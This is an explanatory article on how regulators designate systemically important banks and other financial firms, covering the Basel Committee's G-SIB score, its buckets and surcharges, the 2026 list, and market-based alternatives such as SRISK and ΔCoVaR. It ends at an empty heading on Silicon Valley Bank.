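# Designating systemically important financial institutions and the extra requirements placed on them

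## What does it mean to designate an institution as systemically important?

A systemically important financial institution (SIFI) is a bank, insurer or other financial company whose failure regulators believe could seriously harm the financial system and the economy. Designating a company means officially naming it as a SIFI, which triggers extra requirements, chiefly that it fund more of its business with shareholders' money. The best-known designations come from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, which has published a list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) each November since 2011. The latest list, released on 25 November 2026, contains 29 banks, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). National authorities keep their own lists, and the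 United States has also designated a few companies that are not banks.

### Costs that the owners do not bear

When an ordinary company fails, most of the losses fall on its owners and lenders, who took the risk knowingly and earned a return for it. The failure of a large bank also hurts people who never dealt with it. Other banks lose money they had lent to it, frightened lenders lend less to similar firms, and businesses with no connection to the trouble cannot borrow. Economists call such costs negative externalities.

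Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank with more than $600 billion of assets, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day, a money market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar each, and investors rushed to withdraw money from other funds as well. Companies that depended on those funds for short-term loans then struggled to borrow.

American International Group (AIG), an insurer, had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. As the securities fell in price, AIG owed those banks more cash collateral than it could raise. On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend it up to $85 billion because officials feared its default would harm the firms on the other side of its contracts.

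Lehman's collapse hurt its creditors and many bystanders, while AIG's rescue shifted the risk to the public. Rescues also create what economists call moral hazard. Lenders who expect the government to save a firm charge it less interest and watch it less closely. The Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors that wrote the method for scoring G-SIBs, says in *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of its standards, that expecting rescues increases risk-taking, weakens market discipline, distorts competition and eventually makes distress more likely.

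### Capital, and why banks choose too little of it

The main remedy is capital, which is funding that the bank never has to repay. It consists of the money shareholders put in when they bought shares, plus the profits the bank kept. Regulators speak of banks "holding" capital, but they don't mean cash in a vault. Common equity tier 1 (CET1) is the strictest regulatory measure of capital, and it absorbs losses first.

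Take a bank with $100 billion of assets. It has borrowed $94 billion from depositors and other lenders, and the remaining $6 billion is CET1. Regulators count each asset more or less heavily according to its assumed risk, and the total is the bank's risk-weighted assets. With round numbers for the weights, the calculation looks like this:

| Asset | Amount ($bn) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($bn) |
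|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Loans to companies | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

The bank's CET1 ratio is $6 billion divided by $60 billion, or 10%. If it lost $3 billion on its company loans, CET1 would fall to $3 billion, risk-weighted assets would fall to $57 billion, and the ratio would drop to about 5.3%. The bank would still own more than it owes. A loss of $7 billion instead would wipe out the shareholders' equity and leave the bank owing $1 billion more than it owns.

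A surcharge is the extra CET1 that a designated bank must have, measured as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee sets surcharges between 1% and 3.5%. At 2%, the bank above would need another $1.2 billion of CET1, which it could raise by selling shares or keeping more of its profits.

The bank's owners would probably not add this capital unprompted. Suppose the extra $1.2 billion halves the bank's yearly chance of failure, from 1% to 0.5%, and costs $60 million a year more than the borrowing it replaces. The owners would lose roughly their $6 billion stake if the bank failed, so the lower risk saves them about $30 million a year on average, half of the added cost. If failure would also cost everybody else $50 billion, the same capital saves outsiders $250 million a year on average, more than four times the added cost. Owners who consider only their own savings therefore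 choose too little capital from society's point of view, and the shortfall grows with the harm that failure would do to others.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones with much precision. The US Federal Reserve's 2015 white paper *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* considers several ways of setting surcharges and concludes that all of them are highly sensitive to their assumptions. The direction of the argument is more secure than any number it produces.

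### Likelihood of failure, harm from failure, and failing together

Designation addresses the harm that one firm's failure would cause. People often confuse this harm with the probability that the firm will fail, or with the harm from many firms failing at once.

The Basel Committee measures a bank's systemic importance by the impact its failure would have on the global financial system and the wider economy, not by how likely the bank is to fail. It compares this measure to "loss given default", the lender's term for the amount lost if a borrower fails to pay. Supervisors may sometimes use their judgment to adjust a bank's score, but they must not take the bank's riskiness into account.

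A bank is therefore listed because of the harm its failure would do, not because it is in trouble. That is why JP Morgan Chase is the only bank in the highest occupied band of the 2026 list, as Yicai Global reported, and why a small, reckless lender would not appear at all. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, which serves central banks) and the FSB observed in 2009 that large institutions with plenty of capital and simple businesses can even be a source of stability under stress.

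Regulators designate institutions based on the harm their failure would cause, but the capital surcharge makes failure less likely and does little to reduce that harm. The Federal Reserve connects the two through what it calls expected impact, which is the harm from a firm's failure multiplied by the probability that it fails. If one bank's failure would do five times the harm of another's, the first bank must be one-fifth as likely to fail for their expected impacts to be equal. Other requirements, such as debt that can absorb losses and plans for an orderly wind-down, aim to reduce the harm itself.

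A list of firms that are each important on their own largely misses the risk that many smaller firms will fail together. For example, if twenty modest lenders have all financed the same kind of office building, a fall in office prices could make them all fail, and borrowers would lose twenty lenders at once, even though none of them matters much alone. The IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) describes such clusters and concludes that strong similarity between firms can have much the same effect as large size.

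Economists have proposed measures that start from the whole system. In *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) pointed out that regulators need to calibrate their tools for the system but apply them to each firm, and offered a method for dividing system-wide risk among institutions. The Basel Committee preferred a set of reported indicators, which it considered relatively simple and more robust than the models then available. Supervisors could check these figures, but the resulting measure did not directly estimate how likely banks are to fail at the same time.

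### From the 2009 criteria to the first list

In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked for guidelines on how to tell whether an institution, market or instrument is systemically important. Most G20 members had no formal definition. The IMF, BIS and FSB answered in October with three criteria:

- **Size** is the volume of financial services that a firm provides.
- **Substitutability** is the extent to which others could provide the same services if the firm failed. A clearing house that settles most trades in a market may have no replacement, even if few firms have lent it money.
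- **Interconnectedness** covers the links through which distress at one firm makes distress at others more likely. It depends on the number of links and on the size of each exposure.

An institution's size and the difficulty of replacing its services determine the direct damage its failure would cause, and its interconnectedness determines how far that damage would spread. The three factors matter most in combination, since a large firm with many connections is more dangerous than an equally large one with few.

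The IMF, BIS and FSB staff doubted that these criteria could become a precise test. A firm's importance changes with circumstances. In a panic, the failure of a minor firm can make investors doubt every firm that resembles it. A background paper, the FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions* (2009), reports that six of the countries that answered a survey for the project declined even to rank the factors, partly because importance is so hard to judge in advance. The staff suggested a scorecard with grades from A to E and room for comments. They warned that a sharp line between systemic and other firms could cause regulators to overlook threats, and that overly specific criteria would encourage firms to game them.

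In July 2010 the United States enacted the Dodd-Frank Act, which called for stricter standards for the largest banks. It also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators that can designate nonbanks, meaning financial companies other than banks and bank holding companies. In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) named its first 29 global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). The FSB's *Policy Measures to Address Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2011) defined such institutions as those whose distress or disorderly failure would cause significant disruption because of their "size, complexity and systemic interconnectedness". Its *Update of group of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs)* (2012) added two banks to the list and removed three.

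### A yearly formula or a decision on each case

Authorities now designate institutions in two main ways. For global banks, they apply a published formula every year. Each bank reports a fixed set of figures, the Basel Committee converts them into a score, and a bank that scores above the cutoff is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) unless supervisors find exceptional grounds to depart from the result. US law applies a similar method to the country's own banks. Under the Federal Reserve (2015) rule, a large bank holding company calculates its own systemic importance and becomes a G-SIB if the result passes a set threshold.

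FSOC decides case by case whether to designate a US nonbank. It investigates the company, considers how the company's material financial distress would affect the country's financial stability, and then votes.

Applying the formula can be routine, with nobody having to set out how a bank might fail or who would suffer if it did. In November 2026, the authorities used data from the end of 2025 to move the French bank BNP Paribas up one band, and the French supervisor notified it of the result. Its surcharge will be 2% of risk-weighted assets from January 2028 (BNP Paribas, 2026). The Japanese bank MUFG moved down, and its surcharge falls to 1% (Walker, 2026).

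The main advantage of this method is its predictability. The FSB promised in 2011 to make the method and data public so that markets and institutions could replicate its results. Some uncertainty remains, because a score that measures a bank's share of a worldwide total can rise when other banks shrink. The Federal Reserve removed this effect from one of its two calculations by fixing the total, as it explained in *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015).

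Banks can also use that predictability to plan around the rule. The Basel Committee publishes its thresholds and totals partly so that banks can see how their actions would change their scores, and it wants to give them a reason to become less systemically important. A bank may respond by shrinking a business whose failure would be dangerous. It may instead lower the reported figure without reducing the danger, which is the gaming the 2009 staff had in mind.

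The formula adapts slowly to change. Its indicators describe activities that regulators thought important when they chose them, and IMF, BIS and FSB staff cautioned that indicators are poor at catching new trends and usually leave out firms outside regulation. The data are also old by the time they affect a bank's requirement. BNP Paribas's new surcharge, for example, will take effect two years after the date of the figures used to calculate it. Supervisors have some discretion, but the Basel Committee expects them to use it rarely and to document their reasons. It also expects stronger justification from a home supervisor who wants to lower a bank's requirement than from one who wants to raise it, presumably to discourage favours to national champions.

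An investigation can examine the particular risks of an unusual business. AIG is the obvious example. In 2008 the danger lay in its derivatives contracts and the collateral it might have to post, and a scoring system built for ordinary insurance could easily have missed it. But under this approach a company cannot work out in advance whether regulators will designate it or what change would persuade regulators to lift the designation. Investigations also take time and staff, so an authority can complete only a few, and it may treat two similar companies differently because it examined only one of them.

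The methods also expose regulators to challenge at different times. Most objections to a formula come while officials are writing it. The Federal Reserve adjusted how its 2015 rule counted short-term wholesale funding, which is borrowing from professional lenders that falls due soon, after objections in public comments. Once the rule is final, a bank that dislikes its score can dispute little except the data and the arithmetic. A case-by-case designation rests on a written judgment about one company, and that company can contest the evidence, the reasoning and the regulators' reading of the statute, including in court.

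## How does the Basel Committee's score pick out global systemically important banks?

The Basel Committee scores a bank by its average share of thirteen quantities that the world's large banks report each year. A bank is a G-SIB if its average share reaches 1.3%, and a larger share brings a larger surcharge. The committee has changed its mind several times about which quantities to count.

### The banks in the sample

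The Basel Committee calculates each bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks, which stands in for the global banking sector. The sample starts with the 75 largest banks by total exposures, a measure that adds up loans, securities, derivatives and commitments without weighting them for risk. The committee adds any bank that was a G-SIB the year before, unless supervisors agree on a compelling reason to leave it out. National supervisors may add others. The sample for the end of 2024 included 19 Chinese banks and 12 American ones.

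Most banks in the sample are not G-SIBs, but their figures are included in the totals against which the committee measures each bank. Banks outside the sample with exposures above €200 billion must publish the same figures. They receive no score and do not count towards the totals.

Each bank reports for its whole group, including foreign subsidiaries, and the committee compares the amounts in euros. For the 2025 list, most banks reported figures as of 31 December 2024, but the FSB (2025) notes that Canadian banks reported as of October 2024 and Japanese and Indian banks as of March 2025.

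### Thirteen indicators in five categories

The score has five categories, each counting for 20%. Three are the criteria from 2009, which are size, interconnectedness and substitutability. The committee added cross-jurisdictional activity because a bank with a wide international reach is harder for authorities to wind down together, and its failure does damage in more places. It also added a complexity category because a complicated bank takes more time and money to wind down.

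The totals below come from the Basel Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, which has the data behind the scores. The last column, calculated from the totals and the weights, gives the amount that would raise a bank's overall score by one basis point ("point" for short) if the sample total stayed the same.

| Category | Indicator | Weight | Sample total, end of 2024 (€bn) | Amount worth one point (€bn) |
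|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 112,282 | 56 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims on foreigners | 10% | 26,525 | 27 |
| | Liabilities to foreigners | 10% | 21,778 | 22 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,305 | 17 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,117 | 17 |
| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | 20,204 | 30 |
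| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 6.67% | 227,864 | 342 |
| | Payments | 6.67% | 3,448,906 | 5,173 |
| | Underwriting | 3.33% | 9,105 | 27 |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 493,546 | about 1,500 |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | 6.67% | 715,872 | 1,074 |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | 756 | 1.1 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 4,445 | 6.7 |

Securities outstanding are the shares and bonds the bank has issued. Assets under custody are securities it keeps safe for clients. Underwriting means helping companies and governments sell new shares and bonds. Trading volume covers trades in existing securities. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties agree directly instead of on an exchange. The indicator measures their notional amount, the sum used to calculate the payments, which is usually far more than either side could lose. Level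 3 assets have no observable market price, so the bank has to value them with its own models.

As the last column shows, a bank would need another €56 billion of total exposures to gain one point through size, but only €1.1 billion of Level 3 assets, which are hard to value, to gain one through complexity. This difference comes from the equal weights, a convention that statisticians have criticised, and from the small amount of Level 3 assets that banks hold. The committee did not decide that a euro of these assets is fifty times as dangerous as a euro of ordinary lending.

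### The formula and the cap

The committee first works out a score for each indicator, in basis points:

Indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the sample total)

A bank with 3% of the sample's exposures therefore scores 300 for size. The category score is the average of the indicator scores in that category. In substitutability, custody and payments each count twice as much as underwriting and trading volume. The overall score is then:

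Overall score = (size + cross-jurisdictional activity + interconnectedness + complexity + substitutability, counted up to 500) ÷ 5

The committee rounds the result to the nearest whole point.

An invented bank has total exposures of €3,370 billion. Dividing this by the sample total of €112,282 billion gives a size score of 300 basis points. Its claims on foreigners are €600 billion, which scores 226, and its liabilities to foreigners are €380 billion, which scores 174. Its cross-jurisdictional score is their average, 200. In this example, the same calculation gives 250 for interconnectedness, 900 for substitutability and 350 for complexity.

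| Category | Score before the cap | Score after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 300 | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | 250 | 250 |
| Substitutability | 900 | 500 |
| Complexity | 350 | 350 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 200 | 200 |
| Average | 400 | 320 |

Without the cap this bank would face a surcharge of 2% of its risk-weighted assets. With the cap, it faces 1.5%.

The committee introduced the cap after it found in 2013 that substitutability was affecting some scores more than it had intended. The banks concerned were dominant in payments, underwriting or custody, where a few firms can have very large shares. A bank with €30 trillion under custody would hold about 13% of the sample total. Without the cap, custody alone would give it 88 points, two-thirds of the score needed to be a G-SIB.

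The cap limits the category to 100 points of the overall score. It also removes the incentive for a bank well above the limit to reduce these activities. The bank in the example could give up two-fifths of its share of custody, payments, underwriting and trading without lowering its score. A bank that dominates the payment system is hard to replace, which is the danger the category is meant to measure, so the cap takes effect where the concern is greatest.

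### Buckets, surcharges and the 2026 list

A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB. The committee divides the scale above that cutoff into buckets, each 100 points wide. The table shows the buckets and the banks that the FSB placed in each one in November 2026.

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
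| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, BNY Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto-Dominion, Wells Fargo |

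The committee deliberately keeps the top bucket empty so that even the most systemically important bank has a reason not to become more so. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point from one bucket to the next, but by a full point between buckets 4 and 5, which is the increase JPMorgan Chase would face if it moved up. If a bank's score rose beyond the existing scale, the committee would add another bucket of the same width with a higher surcharge.

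The same 29 banks were on the list in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but some changed buckets. In 2025, Bank of America and ICBC moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and Deutsche Bank moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1 (FSB, 2025). ICBC was the first Chinese bank to reach bucket 3, according to the Chinese business press report *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (第一财经, 2026). In 2026, BNP Paribas also moved to bucket 3, which had grown from two banks to five in two years, and MUFG dropped to bucket 1.

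In both years the FSB attributed the moves mainly to changes in the banks' activities, with complexity contributing most. One reason may be that two of the three complexity indicators in the table have small totals, so a few billion euros of hard-to-value assets or trading securities can shift a score by several points, while the same amount of ordinary lending would barely change it.

A single point can raise a bank's surcharge. A bank whose score rises from 329 to 330 must hold another 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets in CET1, or €4 billion if those assets total €800 billion, while a rise from 230 to 329 leaves the surcharge unchanged. The committee gives banks time to meet a higher surcharge, which applies from the January fourteen months after the list is published. A lower surcharge applies at once unless the national authority delays it.

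### What supervisors can change

The formula's result is provisional. Supervisors collect the figures from the second quarter of the year and check them between June and August. The authorities responsible for a bank, mainly its home supervisor and the supervisors of countries where it operates, can then propose an adjustment. The committee makes a recommendation, and the FSB and national authorities make the final decision in consultation with it. The Basel Committee (2025) approved the results on 2 October 2025 and sent them to the FSB, which published the list in November.

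Supervisors can use this power to add a bank that scores below 130 or to move one between buckets. They may draw on extra data the committee collects for the purpose, or on facts that are hard to put in numbers, such as a major restructuring. A proposal must make a material difference, such as changing the bank's surcharge. Supervisors may not argue that the bank is unlikely to fail or that their country has good arrangements for winding down a failed bank.

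A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it, and the reverse is true for a foreign supervisor. The Basel Committee justifies this difference by saying that it is setting minimum standards. The difference also makes it harder for one country to use the process against another country's banks.

### Shares of a moving total

Scores are shares, so the scores of all the banks in the sample add up to 10,000 before the cap and rounding. One bank's score can therefore rise only if other banks' scores fall.

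For example, the sample total for Level 3 assets fell from €658 billion at the end of 2014 to €387 billion at the end of 2017. If a bank had held €20 billion of these assets throughout, its score for the indicator would have risen from 304 to 517, adding 14 points to its overall score.

A bank's score can also fall because the sample's total grows, even if the bank itself doesn't change. The sample's total exposures grew from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, partly because the committee widened the definition of exposures. Over that period, a bank with steady exposures of €2 trillion would have seen its size score fall from 302 to 178 and its overall score drop by about 25 points, though its failure would not obviously have become less harmful.

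If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives and its borrowing from other banks without raising new capital, the system would be more fragile, but no bank's score would change. The cutoff would not reflect this either, because the committee fixed it and the bucket thresholds using data from the end of 2012.

Using shares is still reasonable, because if the committee compared banks with fixed amounts in euros, inflation and economic growth would push more of them over the threshold every year, whether or not they had become more important. Someone would have to keep updating the amounts, and banks would lobby over each update. The score is best read as a ranking of banks against each other, which the committee needs to decide which banks should have more capital than the rest, but it is a poor measure of total risk.

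Using shares also makes the scores harder to interpret from year to year. The committee converts balance-sheet amounts into euros at the end-of-December exchange rate, so a stronger dollar raises American banks' scores and lowers everyone else's. A correction to one bank's data slightly alters the scores of all the others. *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* (Mok, 2026) reported that the combined scores of Chinese lenders had passed those of American ones for the first time, partly because American scores had fallen in size and substitutability. Such a fall can mean that American banks did less business or that they grew more slowly than banks elsewhere.

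The committee publishes the thirteen figures for each bank in the main sample, along with its own totals and thresholds, so outsiders can check much of this. Discrepancies arise when a bank revises its data after publishing them, but the committee reports that these have typically been too small to change any bank's bucket.

### How the committee chose and revised the criteria

The committee set the basic design in 2011. It wanted several indicators because systemic importance has several sources, and it distrusted methods that relied on a few figures or on market prices. It has kept the five equally weighted categories through every revision since, but has adjusted what goes into them, usually after seeing the results.

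The committee introduced the cap on the substitutability score in its 2013 revision but has never regarded it as a satisfactory solution. It proposed removing the cap in March 2017, then decided to keep it after consultation. In its rules, the committee still refers to looking for another way to measure substitutability so that it can remove the cap.

The July 2018 revision, which supervisors first applied to data from the end of 2021, made two substantial changes. The committee added trading volume to the existing twelve indicators and halved the weight of underwriting to make room for it. Underwriting captures a bank's role when securities first go on sale. The committee wanted the new indicator to capture the trouble investors would have buying and selling existing securities if a major dealer disappeared.

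The committee's other change was to count insurance subsidiaries in six of the indicators, among them total exposures and over-the-counter derivatives. Some countries already included these subsidiaries in a bank's reported figures and others left them out, so two similar groups could receive different scores. FedFin's *Global GSIB-Designation Criteria*, an analysis by a consultancy that advises financial firms, judged that the change would be particularly costly for large banks with big insurance businesses. It would be, but this does not address the committee's concern about consistency.

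The most contested revision, in May 2022, concerned the European banking union, which covers the euro countries. One authority supervises the union's large banks and another handles their failure, so European officials had long argued that a French bank's loans in Germany should count as domestic. The committee now calculates a second score for G-SIBs based in the union, which gives them 66% of the reduction they would get if all their business within it were domestic. For example, a bank with an ordinary score of 340 might score 310 on the fully domestic basis. Its second score would be about 320, and it would drop from bucket 3 to bucket 2. The committee made this change through supervisory judgement, without altering the formula. The second score can move a bank between buckets but cannot take it off the list.

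The committee had counted cross-border business because it makes a failed bank harder to wind down and spreads the damage more widely. The banking union helps considerably with winding down a bank, since a single authority can act for all the countries involved, but it does much less to limit the damage. German borrowers who depend on a French bank would lose their lender if it failed, whoever supervised it. A partial reduction is a defensible compromise, though neither reason justifies 66% in particular.

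The carve-out is important for banks that do much of their foreign business inside the union. It halves the cross-border activity that counts for BNP Paribas, according to *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border G-Sib activity* (Mok, 2026). Three weeks after that article appeared, the bank nevertheless moved up to bucket 3.

The Basel Committee reviewed its method every three years until November 2021, when it switched to continuous monitoring. It then looked at banks that shrink their positions around the end of the year, when it takes its measurements. In March 2024 it proposed that banks report averages over the year, and asked whether to exempt some banks to limit the amount of data it demands. The Financial Services Forum (2024), which represents the largest American banks, replied that no jurisdiction should adopt its own averaging method before there is an international agreement,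 because scores would no longer be comparable.

On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published its final rules on banks that shrink at year-end and opened a consultation on the wider G-SIB method. One idea under discussion would raise the threshold for publishing the thirteen figures from €200 billion to €350 billion of exposures. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculated that this would release 24 banks, or 60% of those that now report without being in the main sample. None of them contributes to the totals, so no score would change. The treatment of the banking union matters more, since Mok reports that the consultation could make the European banks' allowance a lasting part of the framework.

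## Does the score measure the harm a bank's failure would do?

Nobody can check the scores directly, because they concern failures that have not happened. Busch, Cappelletti and colleagues (2021) note in *How useful is market information for the identification of G-SIBs?* that even after a bank defaults, it is hard to separate the damage it did from the effects of other events at the time. Governments also tend to intervene before a bank fails. When Credit Suisse, a G-SIB, came close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS, so nobody could observe the harm an uncontrolled failure would have done.

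Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as comparing the scores with past rescues. *Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* (2017), a paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, ranked 27 US banks by their 2015 scores and by the government support they received in 2007–09. The six banks with the highest scores were among the seven that had received the most support. The other was Ally Financial, a car lender formerly called GMAC, which ranked fifth by support but only 17th by score. State Street, a custody bank, ranked eighth by score and 20th by support. This is weak evidence either way, since the banks had changed by 2015 and governments support a bank partly because it is in trouble.

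### Equal weights and unequal influence

The Basel Committee weights its five categories equally to avoid favouring any one source of systemic importance. Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2016), in *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring*, objected that equal weights do not give the categories equal influence. If banks' scores are similar in one category but vary widely in another, the second largely determines the ranking.

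Take four invented banks and two indicators, size and custody, each with a weight of 50%. The average bank scores 100 on both.

| Bank | Size | Custody | Average | Size ÷ 10 | Custody ÷ 50 | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 150 | 130 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 110 | 50 | 80 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 90 | 150 | 120 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 90 | 50 | 70 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

Bank B is ahead of bank C in size and behind it in custody. On the plain average, C finishes 40 points ahead, because the banks differ five times as much in custody as in size. The correction divides each score by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the banks are spread, which is 10 for size and 50 for custody. B and C then tie. With all five categories, the formula is:

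Corrected score = (x₁/σ₁ + x₂/σ₂ + x₃/σ₃ + x₄/σ₄ + x₅/σ₅) ÷ 5

Here x is the bank's score in a category and σ is the standard deviation of that category across banks.

The real indicators also differ in this way. Among 106 banks at the end of 2014, the standard deviation was 283 basis points for custody and 91 for securities outstanding. The cap on substitutability partly corrects this, reducing that category's standard deviation from 183 to 124. It also lowered JPMorgan Chase's overall score from 629 to 495, which moved the bank out of the top bucket and reduced the capital it needed by about €12 billion.

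When Benoit and his co-authors removed the cap and applied their correction, they identified the same 30 G-SIBs but put some in different buckets. Bank of America and ICBC moved up a bucket, HSBC and Morgan Stanley moved down, and the total capital from surcharges rose from €259 billion to €266 billion. With data from a year earlier, China Construction Bank joined the list, while Standard Chartered and State Street left it. Some of the moves between buckets depend on the new boundaries, which the economists placed at large gaps between the corrected scores. Their published version, *Pitfalls in systemic-risk scoring* (2019), used 119 banks and again concluded that the official method severely distorts how much capital each bank must have.

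The objection shows that the score does not work as the committee intended, but it does not show that the corrected score better measures the harm a failure would do. Dividing a category by its standard deviation amounts to changing its weight. With the 2014 figures, size and interconnectedness would each count for about a quarter of the score and substitutability for about 14%. Those weights are right only if every category should contribute equally to the differences between banks' scores. If a bank with 15% of the world's custody business is far harder to replace than one with 1%, the wide spread in substitutability scores is useful information, and the correction discards some of it.

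The Office of Financial Research thinks the official score gives too little weight to substitutability. In 2016, JPMorgan Chase announced that it would stop settling trades in US government securities, leaving Bank of New York Mellon as the only provider. The change would make that bank harder to replace but would not raise its score. In 1985, an operational failure forced the same bank to borrow $23 billion from the Federal Reserve.

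In a letter to the committee, Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2017) criticised the effect of exchange rates on the scores. JPMorgan Chase significantly reduced its indicators in dollars between 2014 and 2015, but the dollar's rise against the euro cancelled the effect on its score. They proposed holding exchange rates constant from one year to the next, which would fix this problem whatever weights the committee chose.

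### Measures based on share prices

Another test is to compare the official ranking with one based on market prices. SRISK and ΔCoVaR are the two best-known market-based measures.

SRISK, which the economists Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed, estimates how much capital a bank would lack in a crisis:

SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − L)

D is the bank's debt and W is the market value of its shares. The fraction k is the proportion of its assets that the bank should fund with equity, often set at 8%. L is the fraction of W that the bank would be expected to lose if the stock market fell sharply, for instance by 40% in six months. With k at 8%, a bank with $900 billion of debt and $100 billion of shares that would lose 60% of their value has an SRISK of $72 billion − $36.8 billion, or $35.2 billion. Negative results count as zero. *What is the information content of the SRISK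 measure* (2014) points out that total liabilities are the only balance-sheet figure needed. The other data come from stock prices.

ΔCoVaR, from Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, uses value at risk (VaR). A 99% VaR is the loss that an investment should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The measure is the difference between two such losses for the market as a whole:

ΔCoVaR = market VaR when the bank is in distress − market VaR when the bank is in its normal state

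In the simplest version, ΔCoVaR equals β × (the bank's loss on a one-in-a-hundred day − its loss on a median day), where β measures how strongly the market's worst returns move with the bank's. If the bank's shares lose 5% on a one-in-a-hundred day and nothing on a median day, and β is 0.4, ΔCoVaR is 2 percentage points. The calculation needs only past prices for the bank's shares and a market index, but it cannot cover banks without listed shares, such as Rabobank.

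SRISK estimates the damage a market crash would do to a bank. ΔCoVaR is closer to what the Basel Committee wants to measure, because it estimates the market loss that accompanies trouble at the bank. But ΔCoVaR is still a correlation, so it can be high because the same bad news hurts the bank and everyone else.

Busch and colleagues compared ΔCoVaR with the official scores for 2014 to 2018. They left out three big Chinese banks whose shares tended to move against world markets in bad times, because under ΔCoVaR those banks' failure would count as a benefit to the world. For the remaining banks, the correlation between ΔCoVaR and the official score was only 0.30. If regulators had used ΔCoVaR to list the same number of banks, about 58% of those banks would also have been on the official list, compared with roughly 40% if they had picked banks at random.

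Other comparisons also find large differences. *CoVaR with volatility clustering, heavy tails and non-linear dependence* (2020) reports an average gap of around 30% even with different indicator weights. *Contemporaneous Transmission Networks and Systemic Risk in European Banking* (2026) ranks 51 banks by their estimated impact on the system. CaixaBank ranked in the top five in about 65% of repeated runs and Intesa Sanpaolo in about 57%, although neither is a G-SIB. The rankings agree better at the very top. In the Office of Financial Research's comparison, the four largest US banks by total exposures were also the top four by ΔCoVaR, in the same order.

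The disagreement doesn't show which ranking is wrong, and share prices have serious weaknesses as a guide to harm. Markets tend to be calm before a crisis. If the shares of the bank in the SRISK example doubled in value during a boom, its SRISK would fall from $35.2 billion to zero, even if its debts and links to other banks had not changed. In September 2016, SRISK was zero for Wells Fargo, one of the four largest US banks, apparently because its share price was relatively stable. Average ΔCoVaR jumped in 2008–09, but mainly because bank shares were already falling sharply.

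Prices also reflect expected bailouts, which lower a bank's borrowing costs and may support its shares in bad times. Since governments are most likely to rescue the banks whose failure would do the most harm, prices may understate those banks' importance. A 2015 study by researchers at the Office of Financial Research found signs of this effect in the cost of insuring against bank defaults, beginning with banks that had $50 billion to $150 billion of assets.

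The same office warns that market measures are unlikely to detect substitutability. Covas (2017) used a market-based measure of systemic risk to defend the cap in *Rationale for Keeping the Cap on the Substitutability Category*, a paper for the Clearing House, which is owned by large banks. A market-based measure is poorly suited to deciding how much substitutability should count.

Market data are also an ambiguous guide to the weights. Busch and colleagues used ΔCoVaR to derive new weights of 43% for cross-jurisdictional activity, 27% for size and zero for interconnectedness, whose indicators added little to the others. The statistical correction would instead give interconnectedness the largest weight. The regression behind the market-based weights explained only about 15% of the variation in ΔCoVaR, so it is a weak basis for replacing the present weights.

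### How much the score adds to size

The thirteen indicators may mostly measure how big a bank is. In the international data, the size category has a correlation of 0.81 with the overall score. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because size makes up a fifth of the score and most other indicators are amounts of money that grow with the bank.

*Size is Overrated*, a March 2018 commentary from Money and Banking, examined 40 US bank holding companies. Total assets explained 87% of the variation in scores among all 40, but only 22% among the 34 smallest.

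The other indicators therefore matter most below the very top, where a regulator using size alone would choose different banks. U.S. Bancorp had more assets ($454 billion) than the custody banks Bank of New York Mellon ($374 billion) and State Street ($256 billion), but it scored 41, while they scored 160 and 148. Whether ranking these banks by assets would have been a mistake depends on how much damage the loss of a custodian would do, and that harm is hard to observe.

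### Silicon Valley Bank

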